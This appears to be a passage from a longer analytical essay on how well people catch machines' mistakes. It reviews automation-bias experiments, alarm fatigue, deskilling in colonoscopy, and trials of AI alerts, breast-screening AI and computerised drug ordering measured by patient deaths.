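A supervised machine's safety depends partly on how often people catch its mistakes. Experimenters can measure this by making a machine give wrong answers.

A good experiment also includes people who work without the machine. Comparing how people perform with wrong advice and with right advice shows how much they depend on the machine, but not how many would have made the same mistake alone.

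### A chatbot with wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the University of Pennsylvania gave 359 people seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say it costs 10.

A third of the participants worked alone, and the rest could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For about half the questions, hidden instructions made the chatbot confidently give the tempting wrong answer.

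| Situation | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer about 80% of the time. That figure overstates the harm from the wrong advice, because many of them would have reached the same tempting answer themselves. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure.

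The chatbot also made people more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time. Those with access to it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it. This could be dangerous in a hospital, since a doctor who feels sure has less reason to ask a colleague.

But people can miss most of a machine's mistakes and still gain from using it. If *p* is the share of questions that the chatbot gets right, people with and without it do equally well when:

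*71.0 × p + 31.5 × (1 − p) = 45.8*

This gives a *p* of about 36%, assuming that people would use the chatbot in the same way however accurate it was. Any chatbot right more often than that would have raised the average score, as this one did. So poor supervision alone doesn't make a team worse than a person working without a machine, but it can if the machine is wrong very often or makes more dangerous mistakes than the person would have.

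### Time pressure

In a second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave nearly half of them only 30 seconds per question. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly chosen question.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Followed right advice after asking for it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
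| Followed wrong advice after asking for it | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit made people less accurate, but it didn't make them follow wrong advice more often. They still did slightly better with the chatbot than without it.

A later analysis of the pooled experiments seems to contradict this. It found that time pressure increased what Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender", or adopting a machine's answer with little scrutiny. But it compared surrender only with successful corrections, so it left out cases where people rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and still got the question wrong. Among all cases where people had consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer, time pressure raised the share of these failed corrections by about eight percentage points, to 14%, while the share of successful corrections fell by about 12 points, to 6%.

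Some people in a hurry therefore seem to have doubted the machine but lacked the time to work out the right answer. Others may have run out of time and left the question blank, which the researchers counted as wrong. Doubting the machine may not be enough for a Patriot crew with a minute to decide, or a driver with a second.

In a third experiment, though, paying people for correct answers and telling them immediately whether they were right raised the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%.

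### Radiologists and doctors

Radiologists make similar mistakes with mammograms. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. For each one, they saw a suggested rating from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

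| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The study compared ratings made with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. Some of those 12 mammograms may have been difficult anyway, but that seems unlikely to explain gaps of 37 to 60 percentage points.

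A rating that is too high may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, and one that is too low may leave a cancer untreated. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to accept suggestions that were too high, which would cause needless tests and worry but fewer deaths than missed cancers.

In a later study, the typical radiologist's cancer detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Measurements of eye movements suggest this happened because the radiologists looked at these cases less often and for less time. A radiologist is much less useful as a check on the AI if the AI influences where they look.

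*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether doctors trained in AI catch its mistakes. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. Half of them received recommendations without errors, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

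| | Recommendations without errors | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the errors lowered the reasoning score by 14 percentage points and the rate of correct diagnoses by 18. These averages include the three cases with good advice, so the effect on the other three was probably larger. If the two groups did equally well on the cases with good advice, the doctors given bad advice on the other three correctly diagnosed only about 62% of those three.

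Training therefore didn't fully protect the doctors, although they still got most of the misleading cases right. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor had received it. It also didn't include doctors working without AI, so it doesn't show that flawed advice was worse than no advice.

### A robot in a smoke-filled corridor

People may also follow a machine they have just seen fail. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had a robot lead people to a meeting room at Georgia Tech. For half of the 26 participants in the main experiment, the robot first took a detour through the wrong room. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When the participants came out, the robot pointed them towards an unfamiliar exit rather than the one they had come in by.

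All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it make a mistake a few minutes earlier. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor that the team had not expected everyone to follow it (*Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*).

Following the robot wasn't clearly a mistake in this case, because it was pointing to a real exit. A person who doesn't know a building might reasonably assume that an emergency robot knows a better way out. The study also had no group that evacuated without a robot.

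In a small but more worrying follow-up, the robot directed six people towards a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. Two followed its directions, two stayed beside it until an experimenter fetched them, and two left the way they had come in. In a real fire, the first four might have died. Six people are far too few to estimate how common such behaviour would be, and some of them may have suspected that the emergency was staged.

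Researchers can't easily make such experiments more realistic without endangering or badly frightening people. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes an attempt to use virtual reality instead and acknowledges that the earlier work left many factors unexplored.

### Knowledge of AI

People who know more about AI might rely on it more because they understand what it can do, or less because they understand how it fails. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both effects in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

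Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using the shapes of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which the researchers said came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. In some rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

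People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. They changed their answers 25% of the time after receiving its advice. The figure was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

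This curve measures reliance rather than automation bias, because changing an answer can correct a mistake as well as introduce one. Among participants who had done badly in practice rounds, about half of the changes made by those who knew least about AI were improvements, roughly what chance would produce. Among those who knew most, nearly 70% were improvements. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people decide when to follow it, although people who know about AI probably differ in other ways too.

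Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. Of all trials in those rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the figures were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for other differences.

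The cadets also responded more sensibly to information about the adviser's quality. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told it was extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The public barely distinguished between the two descriptions.

Military training is only one possible explanation. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice questions right compared with the public's 52%, and people who know the answer need less advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between the groups. For example, the public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people, and the cadets took it in 2025.

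### Under-trust and false alarms

People can also cause deaths by rejecting a machine's correct warnings. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

Their figure for under-trust is hard to accept. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make under-trust far more common than over-trust. But only about half of the advice was correct, so the cadets would have had to reject nine out of ten pieces of correct advice. They can't have disagreed with it that often if they identified most aircraft correctly on their own. The count probably includes many trials in which a cadet's first answer was already right, so there was no reason to change it.

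The medical experiment described earlier provides better evidence of under-trust, because doctors who were wrong accepted a language model's correct advice only 64% of the time. But people at work often under-trust machines because they have heard too many false alarms, which the experiment doesn't capture.

Most of the alarms from even a very accurate system will be false if the event it warns about is rare enough. Suppose a hospital monitors 100,000 patients, of whom 100 will have a cardiac arrest. The system sounds an alarm for 99% of the patients who will have one and stays silent for 99% of those who won't. It produces 99 true alarms and 999 false ones; the false ones come from 1% of the 99,900 patients who won't have an arrest.

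*share of alarms that are true = 99 ÷ (99 + 999) ≈ 9%*

A nurse who answers an alarm will find nothing wrong 10 times out of 11. After a few weeks, the nurse may start finishing other tasks before answering.

In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had people do a demanding task while alarms sounded. Most participants answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true, so if only a quarter were true, they answered about a quarter.

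If nurses did the same, and couldn't tell true alarms from false ones, a stricter alarm could save more patients even though it detects fewer arrests:

| | Sensitive alarm | Stricter alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests detected, out of 100 | 99 | 90 |
| False alarms | 999 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 9% | 47% |
| Arrests that nurses respond to | 9 | 43 |

If the nurses answered every alarm, the sensitive setting would be better, because it would alert them to 99 arrests instead of 90. A manufacturer that tests its alarm without nurses could therefore choose the more dangerous setting.

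Nurses probably don't ignore cardiac alarms as readily as students ignore alarms in an experiment, but ignored alarms are a problem in hospitals too. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. Some involved alarms that staff had switched off or couldn't hear, rather than ones they had learned to ignore. The reports also don't show how many patients alarms saved.

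False alarms and automation bias need opposite corrections. Telling staff to trust machines less would help a radiologist who has seen hundreds of correct suggestions and should check them more carefully. But a nurse who has heard hundreds of false alarms should respond to alarms more often, and the same advice could lead the nurse to ignore a real one.

### Deskilling

A person who has relied on a machine for months may also lose the ability to notice its mistakes. Bainbridge predicted this in 1983, but researchers have only recently measured it in doctors who use AI.

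*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancerous. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and afterwards did some colonoscopies with it and some without.

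Budzyń and colleagues looked only at the 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. They report that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth. The 95% confidence interval given by HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true effect could be quite small or very large.

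The study used real patients and experienced doctors, which makes it more relevant to safety than most laboratory work. But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI and had no comparison centres without it, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, raised this concern in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

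One possible cause is that doctors were busier and looked less carefully. The four centres did 795 colonoscopies in the three months before they introduced AI and 1,382 in the three months after.

The patients may also have changed. After doctors began using AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with it, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Many trials have found that AI increases detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have made the doctors less effective. Deskilling could also explain the drop, but only if the doctors lost more skill than the AI made up for. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose that much skill. Doctors could more quickly have got used to waiting for the machine to mark growths, and so searched less actively when it was off.

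No one appears to have replicated the Polish result, and there is some evidence against it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study a reassuring sign that doctors learn from using AI over time. This is plausible because a machine that keeps pointing out growths a doctor has missed could teach the doctor to spot them. Whether doctors gain or lose skill may depend on whether they search for themselves before looking at the machine's marks.

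Even if deskilling is real, it may not increase the number of missed growths overall. Suppose a doctor working alone finds adenomas in 28% of patients, and in 32% with AI, but after getting used to AI finds them in only 22% without it. The doctor will then find fewer than before only if the AI is unavailable for more than 40% of colonoscopies:

*32 × (1 − 0.4) + 22 × 0.4 = 28*

A hospital where the AI is nearly always available could therefore accept some loss of skill among its doctors and still find more adenomas. Losing skill is a greater risk for a pilot or a missile crew, because one machine failure at the wrong moment can kill many people.

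### From the laboratory to real work

These experiments show that people often miss a machine's mistakes, but they can't show how often experts would do so at work.

One reason is that the machines in the experiments were wrong far more often than most real ones. About half of the chatbot's answers and half of the aircraft advice were wrong, as were 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the mammogram study. Rarer mistakes are probably harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Laboratory results may therefore overstate how often people receive bad advice and understate how likely they are to follow it when they do.

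The effect of higher stakes is less clear. The chatbot users became more careful when they could earn 20 cents for each correct answer, and a surgeon with a patient's life at stake might be much more careful. But higher stakes had the opposite effect with the evacuation robot. People tended to stop trusting a robot that made mistakes in the team's earlier simulations, which did not include a realistic emergency, but they followed it when there was real smoke and a real alarm. Fear may make people look for someone or something that seems to know what to do.

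Experts also have more ways to check a machine than participants in most experiments do. A radiologist can compare a scan with last year's or ask a colleague to look at it. These checks help only if the expert has time and suspects that something is wrong. The doctors in Pakistan could use their normal resources and still missed many of the errors.

The experiments are more useful for predicting when people will miss mistakes than how many they will miss. They suggest that people catch more mistakes when they know the task well and have time to work out the answer themselves. A hospital can't use the 80% from the chatbot experiment or the 8% from the West Point one as its own doctors' failure rate.

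A hospital could instead measure directly how often its radiologists catch the software's errors. It could insert known errors into the software's advice on old cases, mix those cases into a radiologist's normal work, and count how many errors the radiologist catches. Airport security services already do something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage and recording whether screeners notice them. The hospital would need to insert errors often enough to get a reliable figure, but not so often that radiologists start to expect them.

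## Deaths and survival in medicine

A hospital can test whether a machine saves lives by letting doctors use it for randomly chosen patients and comparing deaths among them with deaths among the other patients. Random selection should make the two groups about equally ill, and their care should otherwise be about equally good. The hospital doesn't need to know how often its staff catch the machine's mistakes, because the number of deaths reflects everything the team does, including ignoring good advice and following bad advice.

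Medicine has the best evidence on whether human-machine teams reduce deaths, because it can run randomised trials on people, which armies and airlines can hardly do. But most medical trials have measured something else. *When medical AI is lifesaving* (Topol) reviews 88 randomised trials of medical AI, none of which had deaths as its main outcome. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 11 trials in heart medicine, in which AI improved the running of care more often than it reduced deaths. In one of them, emergency patients typically waited 82 minutes to have a blocked artery opened when an alert was used, compared with 96 minutes without it. The shorter wait probably helps some patients, but it doesn't show how many survived because of it.

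### Heart alerts in Taiwan

The trial that prompted Topol's article used deaths as its main outcome. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024) studied 15,965 patients of 39 doctors at two hospitals in Taiwan. An AI model used each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate the patient's risk of dying.

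For a randomly chosen half of the patients, the doctor received the AI's report. If a patient's risk score was higher than those of 95% of a broader reference population, the doctor also got a text message within minutes. For the other half, doctors read the ECG without the AI. A conference abstract on the trial, Lin, Lin and Liu, in *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*, gives the size of each group:

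| Deaths within 90 days | With AI | Without AI | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 3.6% of 8,001 | 4.3% of 7,964 | 0.83 (0.70–0.99) |
| Patients with high-risk ECGs | 16.0% of 709 | 23.0% of 688 | 0.69 (0.53–0.90) |
| Deaths from heart disease among high-risk patients | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.07 (0.01–0.56) |

A hazard ratio compares the death rates of two groups, so 0.83 means a death rate 17% lower with the AI. The true reduction could plausibly be between 1% and 30%.

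The percentages imply about 54 fewer deaths with the AI, about 45 of them among high-risk patients. Other patients died at almost the same rate in both groups. One would expect this if the alerts caused the difference, because doctors received them only for high-risk patients.

Doctors gave the high-risk patients in the AI group more intensive care, more treatment for irregular heartbeats, and more heart scans and blood-salt tests. The lead researcher, Chin Lin, said the patients who benefited most had less obvious signs of illness (Merschel, 2023, *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?*). Doctors would have given intensive care to the obviously ill anyway.

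Fewer deaths from heart disease made up only about a third of the total reduction of 45 deaths, and the rest was from other causes. This is plausible because a high-risk ECG also predicted death from sepsis and cancer in the group without AI. But the range of causes makes it harder to tell which treatments saved people, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't fully know.

Rohan Khera, a cardiologist at Yale who was not involved, suggested to Merschel that patients may instead have done better because doctors watched and tested them more closely, whatever the AI had predicted. Lin had asked the doctors to take the alerts seriously. If Khera is right, the alerts still saved lives, but a simpler warning might have done the same. Researchers could test this by sending some doctors alerts from the AI and others the same number of alerts from an ordinary risk score.

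The trial's estimate of the benefit may also be too high or too low, because both groups of patients were treated in the same hospitals. If intensive care beds were scarce, giving one to a patient because of an alert might have left none for someone in the other group, which would exaggerate the benefit. But doctors may have learned from the alerts to watch all their patients more closely, which would make the benefit look smaller. Many of the researchers may also profit from sales of the system outside Taiwan's military hospitals. The trial is strong evidence that alerts can save lives, but a similar result from independent researchers would make the evidence much stronger.

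### Other randomised trials

An American trial found a larger relative reduction with a different kind of machine, an early warning system called CONCERN, which calculates a patient's risk every hour from nurses' records. Its designers reasoned that nurses often check a patient more closely when they sense something is wrong. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the system uses how often and when nurses make these checks, and shows the resulting score to the whole care team.

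The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, rather than individual patients, to use the system or not. Over about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that the system reduced the risk of death by about 36%.

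CONCERN depends more than most medical AI on the people working with it. If nurses started to rely on the score and checked only the patients it flagged, the system would lose the information it needs to work. The trial hospitals may also have suited it unusually well. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* that the trial took place largely where the system had been developed, and that medical AI often performs worse in new hospitals.

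Other alerts have made no measurable difference to deaths. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, a 2025 trial, tested AI that checks hospital patients' ECGs for signs that the heart is pumping weakly. With the AI, 4.3% of patients died, compared with 4.5% without it (hazard ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.84 to 1.17). The trial therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

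But the AI may have brought no benefit because it didn't lead doctors to order more heart scans, which could have confirmed its suspicions. They ordered scans for 17.1% of patients with the AI and 17.3% without it. In Lin's trial, by contrast, doctors who received alerts treated their patients differently. Kim and colleagues cite a similar result to their own in CoMET, a randomised trial in which a screen showed each patient's risk of deterioration but didn't prompt staff to act. The screen didn't improve patients' outcomes.

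An alert may not need AI to change treatment. The SCREEN trial tested electronic warnings for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 45 wards at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Critical Care Reviews describes it as a stepped-wedge trial, in which wards switch to the new system in a random order. The warnings came from a simple bedside score based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness. Arabi and colleagues, who ran the trial, reported 15% fewer hospital deaths after adjustment (confidence interval 7% to 23%). This supports Khera's suspicion that prompting staff to look again accounts for some of the benefit, though it doesn't show that a simple score would do as well as Lin's AI.

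*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies up to May 2026 in which doctors had used AI with real patients. It found nine, six of them randomised. Only Lin's trial was both randomised and designed mainly to count deaths. The review missed CONCERN, so its count is a little too low. In the nine studies, AI consistently improved steps in care, such as how soon patients with sepsis received antibiotics, but the evidence that patients benefited was much weaker.

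### Studies without randomisation

Most hospitals turn on an alert for everyone, so researchers have to choose a comparison group themselves, and that choice matters more than the number of patients.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) studied software at Stanford Hospital that scored patients from 0 to 100. When a score reached 65, the software alerted a nurse and doctor and told them to meet and work through a checklist. The study compared patients who scored just below 65 with those who scored just above it. This is almost like assigning the alert at random, because a patient who scores 64.9 is about as ill as one who scores 65.1, but only the second triggers an alert.

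The main analysis included about 950 of the 9,938 patients, those with scores close to the threshold. The alert reduced the chance of an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by about 10 percentage points (confidence interval 1 to 20). It reduced deaths by an estimated 0.4 percentage points, but the interval ran from 6.4 fewer to 5.6 more, so the study provides almost no evidence about the alert's effect on survival.

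Stanford's main outcome is also hard to interpret. It counts a transfer to intensive care as a bad event that earlier treatment might prevent, but in Lin's trial more intensive care was probably one way the alerts saved people. Fewer transfers could mean that fewer patients became very ill, or that staff transferred fewer of the patients who needed intensive care.

Gabriel Escobar and colleagues compared hospitals that had an alert with others in the same group that hadn't yet installed it. Taj and colleagues report that the study covered 43,949 stays at 19 US hospitals in which the patient's score crossed the alert threshold. Deaths within 30 days were 16% lower with the alert, or about three fewer per 1,000 eligible patients. Nurses at a remote centre reviewed the alerts before passing them on, so the hospitals had added people as well as software. Hospitals got the alert at different times,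 so a general improvement in care is less likely to explain the result than it would be in a simple before-and-after comparison.

*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studied 164,761 admissions at three smaller Korean hospitals before and after each introduced DeepCARS, software that predicts cardiac arrest from four vital signs. After adjustment, cardiac arrests on the wards fell by 21% and deaths by 15%. None of the hospitals had an emergency response team, so the software may have met a need that such teams meet elsewhere.

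But the main analysis didn't adjust for the calendar year, and most patients with the software were treated in later years than most patients without it. Any other improvements over that time would make the software look better. Another analysis partly addressed this by comparing similar patients from the same hospital and year. Deaths were still lower, though the fall in arrests could have been chance.

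The figures for patients with sepsis are another reason for doubt. Their death rate fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, but cardiac arrests on the ward fell only from 1.7% to 1.1%, so preventing arrests can't explain most of the fall in deaths. Earlier treatment might have helped in other ways, but the study didn't find that patients got stronger antibiotics significantly sooner.

### When staff choose the groups

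Some of the best-known results come from comparing patients whose alerts staff acted on with patients whose alerts staff did not act on. This comparison has a serious flaw, because whether staff acted may have depended on how likely the patient was to survive.

One such study tested TREWS, a sepsis alert that monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals. Roy Adams and colleagues analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged. After adjustment, patients whose alert a doctor or nurse confirmed within three hours were about 19% less likely to die in hospital than the others. Both groups had the alert, so the study compares a quick response with a slow one or none, rather than care with TREWS and care without it.

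Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, used the same kind of comparison to test DeepCARS at a large Korean hospital. The researchers divided the 2,906 admissions that the software flagged into two groups. Patients were in the "AI-guided" group if staff reassessed or treated them within 24 hours, and in the "usual care" group if staff took no further action. Deaths in hospital were 1.70% in the AI-guided group and 2.74% in the usual care group.

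A completely useless alert could produce this pattern. Suppose that software flags 1,000 patients and nothing that staff do afterwards makes any difference. Forty patients will die, ten of them before anyone can respond. Staff then respond to half of the 990 who are still alive:

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responded | 495 | 15 | 3% |
| Staff did not respond | 505 | 25 | 5% |

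The alert appears to have cut deaths by about 40% only because of immortal time bias, since patients who died quickly could never join the group that got a response.

Staff may also respond less often when a patient is already close to death and more treatment would be futile. A well-staffed ward may answer alerts faster and also give better care in general. Both studies adjusted for age and recorded illness, but researchers can't adjust for everything a nurse notices at the bedside.

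The bias can also work against the alert. In Park's study, the patients who got a response had higher risk scores when the alert sounded, which would tend to make the alert look worse. Some of the difference may also be real, since a fast response to sepsis can save a life. These studies are better evidence that a response is associated with survival than that buying the software would reduce deaths. Larger studies of the same kind would be more precise but would still make the wrong comparison.

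### What VITAL-MD could settle

A newer trial of DeepCARS, called VITAL-MD, avoids this flaw. Four Korean hospitals started with their usual warning scores and switched to the software one at a time, in random order. According to the protocol by Kim and colleagues, the trial ran from April 2025 to March 2026, with about 72,700 patients expected. The researchers will compare patients by whether their hospital had switched when they were admitted, regardless of how staff responded to the alerts, so ignored alerts will count against the software.

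The main analysis covers patients whose risk score crosses the alert threshold, and the software can calculate that score in both periods. But if staff on wards with the software measure vital signs more often, more patients with mild problems may cross the threshold, which would lower the arrest rate without helping anyone. Comparing all patients would help detect this.

VITAL-MD could show whether turning on the software reduces cardiac arrests. If it finds a large reduction, the earlier single-hospital results were probably at least partly real. If it finds none, those results may have come mostly from how the groups were defined.

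The new trial is less likely to settle whether the software reduces deaths, which are a secondary outcome. The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that 6.7% of flagged patients would have a cardiac arrest without the software, and that the software would prevent 40% of these arrests. In Park's study, at one of the trial's four hospitals, only 1.6% of flagged patients had an arrest. If the rate is that low again, the trial could easily miss a real benefit. The researchers expect to publish the main results in 2027. Some of them also work for VUNO, which makes the software.

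### Sharing the work of breast screening

The alerts add a warning to a doctor's normal work, whereas AI in breast screening can also determine how much human attention each scan gets. The largest test of this is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. The Lancet published the trial's final results in January 2026.

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. This reduced the total number of readings by 44%.

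| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a woman's clear screening result but before her next screening is due. Radiologists missed some of these cancers, and others grew quickly after the screening. Interval cancers are a better measure than cancers found at screening, because some of those would never have harmed anyone.

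MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI met that standard. The trial shows that AI saved radiologists a great deal of time and probably didn't increase interval cancers by much. It doesn't show that AI reduced them, because the confidence interval includes increases as well as decreases.

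These rates come from 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without it, and from 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Screening with AI therefore found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists may have found many of the other extra cancers a few years before the next screening would have, which could help some women. Others may have been growing too slowly to ever cause symptoms. If AI found dangerous cancers early, later screenings should find fewer of them in the AI group.

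No one has shown that the AI-supported screening reduces deaths. Women with breast cancer often live for many years, so the trial has had too little time to measure survival. It may also be too small. Each group had roughly 400 women with cancer, and if one in ten of them eventually died of it, there would be about 40 deaths per group. A 10% reduction would mean four fewer deaths, which would be impossible to distinguish from chance.

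The trial eases the worry about automation bias. Cancers that radiologists missed because of a wrong low score would mostly appear as interval cancers. The rate of interval cancers didn't noticeably rise, so the bias probably didn't outweigh the AI's help. The trial can't show whether years of working with AI would weaken radiologists' skills, as may have happened with colonoscopy in Poland. It also doesn't show how AI would compare with standard practice in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

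### One technology, two results

The effect of computerised drug ordering can depend heavily on how a hospital introduces it. Doctors type orders instead of writing them by hand, and the software can reject an illegible or dangerous dose, so hospitals expected it to prevent deaths.

In October 2002, the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced a commercial system throughout the hospital over six days. Yong Han and colleagues (2005) studied 1,942 children whom other hospitals had transferred there for specialist care. The share of these children who died rose from 2.8% in the 13 months before the change to 6.6% in the five months after it. After adjustment for how ill the children were, the odds of death were about three times as high as before.

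Han and colleagues suspected that the software had slowed emergency care. Before the change, staff could order drugs while an ambulance was still bringing a critically ill child. Afterwards, they had to wait until the child had arrived and been entered in the system. An order that once took seconds to write could take one or two minutes and about ten clicks. While a nurse or doctor entered orders at a computer, there was one fewer person at the bedside. The hospital had also moved drugs from the intensive care unit to a central pharmacy, so nurses could no longer fetch them directly.

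Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford introduced a commercial ordering system in November 2007. Christopher Longhurst and colleagues (2010) found that the hospital's adjusted average monthly death rate fell by 20% afterwards, an estimated 36 fewer deaths over 18 months. The confidence interval for the reduction ran from less than 1% to 40%.

Stanford had five more years to learn from other hospitals, and adapted its system to local practice before relying on it. Seattle Children's Hospital had also avoided the Pittsburgh result. It used the same company's software as Pittsburgh but had standard sets of orders ready for intensive care from the first day, so a doctor could order several common treatments together. The death rate in its intensive care unit fell from 4.2% to 3.5%, which could be due to chance.

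The Pittsburgh software made doctors and nurses dependent on the computer. Previously, a nurse could act on a doctor's spoken order, but now neither could get a drug until the computer had accepted the order. This check may have prevented some wrong doses, but for a child who needed a drug within a minute, the delay could be more dangerous than those errors.

Neither study proves that the software caused the change in deaths. Both compared a hospital before and after, and Pittsburgh's later period fell in autumn and winter, when children often have severe breathing infections. Stanford had set up a rapid response team in 2005, which may have contributed to its improvement. The two results are also hard to compare, because Pittsburgh's study covered only transferred children and Stanford's covered nearly the whole hospital. Still, the delays in Pittsburgh could plausibly have caused deaths,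 and other hospitals could avoid similar delays and still use the software.

### Minimally invasive and robotic surgery

Surgery shows why it is risky to judge a machine by surrogate outcomes, such as blood loss, rather than by survival. In minimally invasive surgery, a surgeon operates through small cuts with a camera and long instruments, either holding them directly or controlling robotic arms from a console. The surgeon decides where to cut in both cases. Patients usually lose less blood and go home sooner than after open surgery, and many surgeons adopted the method for early cervical cancer before anyone had properly compared survival.

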